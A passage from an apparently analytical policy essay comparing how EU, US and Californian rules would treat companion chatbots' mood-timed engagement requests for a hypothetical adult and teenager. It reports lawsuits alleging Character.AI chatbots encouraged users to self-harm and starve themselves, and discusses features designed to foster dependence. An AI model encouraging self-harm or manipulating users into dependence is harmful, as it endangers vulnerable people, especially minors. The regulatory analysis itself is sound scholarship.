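The proposal's rule on memory shows how a protection can do harm. By default, it would stop chatbots from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations, because a chatbot that remembers yesterday's quarrel can seem like someone who knows the child. But Roeingh notes that a chatbot that forgot a child's suicidal thoughts overnight could miss something vital the next day, so the proposal allows an exception for safety. That exception is easy to defend on any standard of interests, whereas remembering Lily's favourite song might be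 good or bad for her.

The lawsuits so far have mostly concerned graver harms. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* reports that Kentucky is suing Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged self-harm and suicide. In January 2026 the company and Google settled a case brought by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who had killed himself. Courts can treat a child's death as harm without a theory of wellbeing, and the difficult questions are what caused it and who is responsible. Such cases offer little guidance on whether a chatbot has harmed a teenager who is content but sees her friends less often.

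The table sets out how the main tests would probably apply, assuming that both users have the chatbot with mood-timed requests.

| Test | Whose judgement it relies on | Mara | Lily |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Legislators choose the kinds of harm, and regulators and courts decide what is significant | Probably no breach, for lack of significant harm | Possible breach, if harm to her development is likely and serious |
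| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A court's view of what an average consumer would have chosen | Unfair if the requests would keep an average adult online | Unfair if they would keep an average teenager online |
| FTC unfairness | The FTC and courts weigh injuries and benefits, but leave avoidable injuries to the consumer | Hard to prove substantial injury | Harder for her to avoid, but still needs substantial injury |
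| California's SB 243 | Legislators choose the safeguards, and the user decides whether to continue | A notice if she might mistake the chatbot for a person | Also a reminder every three hours to take a break, if the operator knows her age |
| EU proposals of 2026 | The user, if she is an adult, and legislators and regulators if she is a minor | A switch to turn off the simulated relationship | No simulated relationship likely to make her dependent |

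The two users' treatment differs most in the last row. The day before Lily turned eighteen, her approval of the chatbot couldn't justify a feature likely to make her dependent on it. Two days later, the company could offer her that feature as long as she could switch it on or off, although four years with a less affectionate version would have taught her little about whether she wanted to use it.
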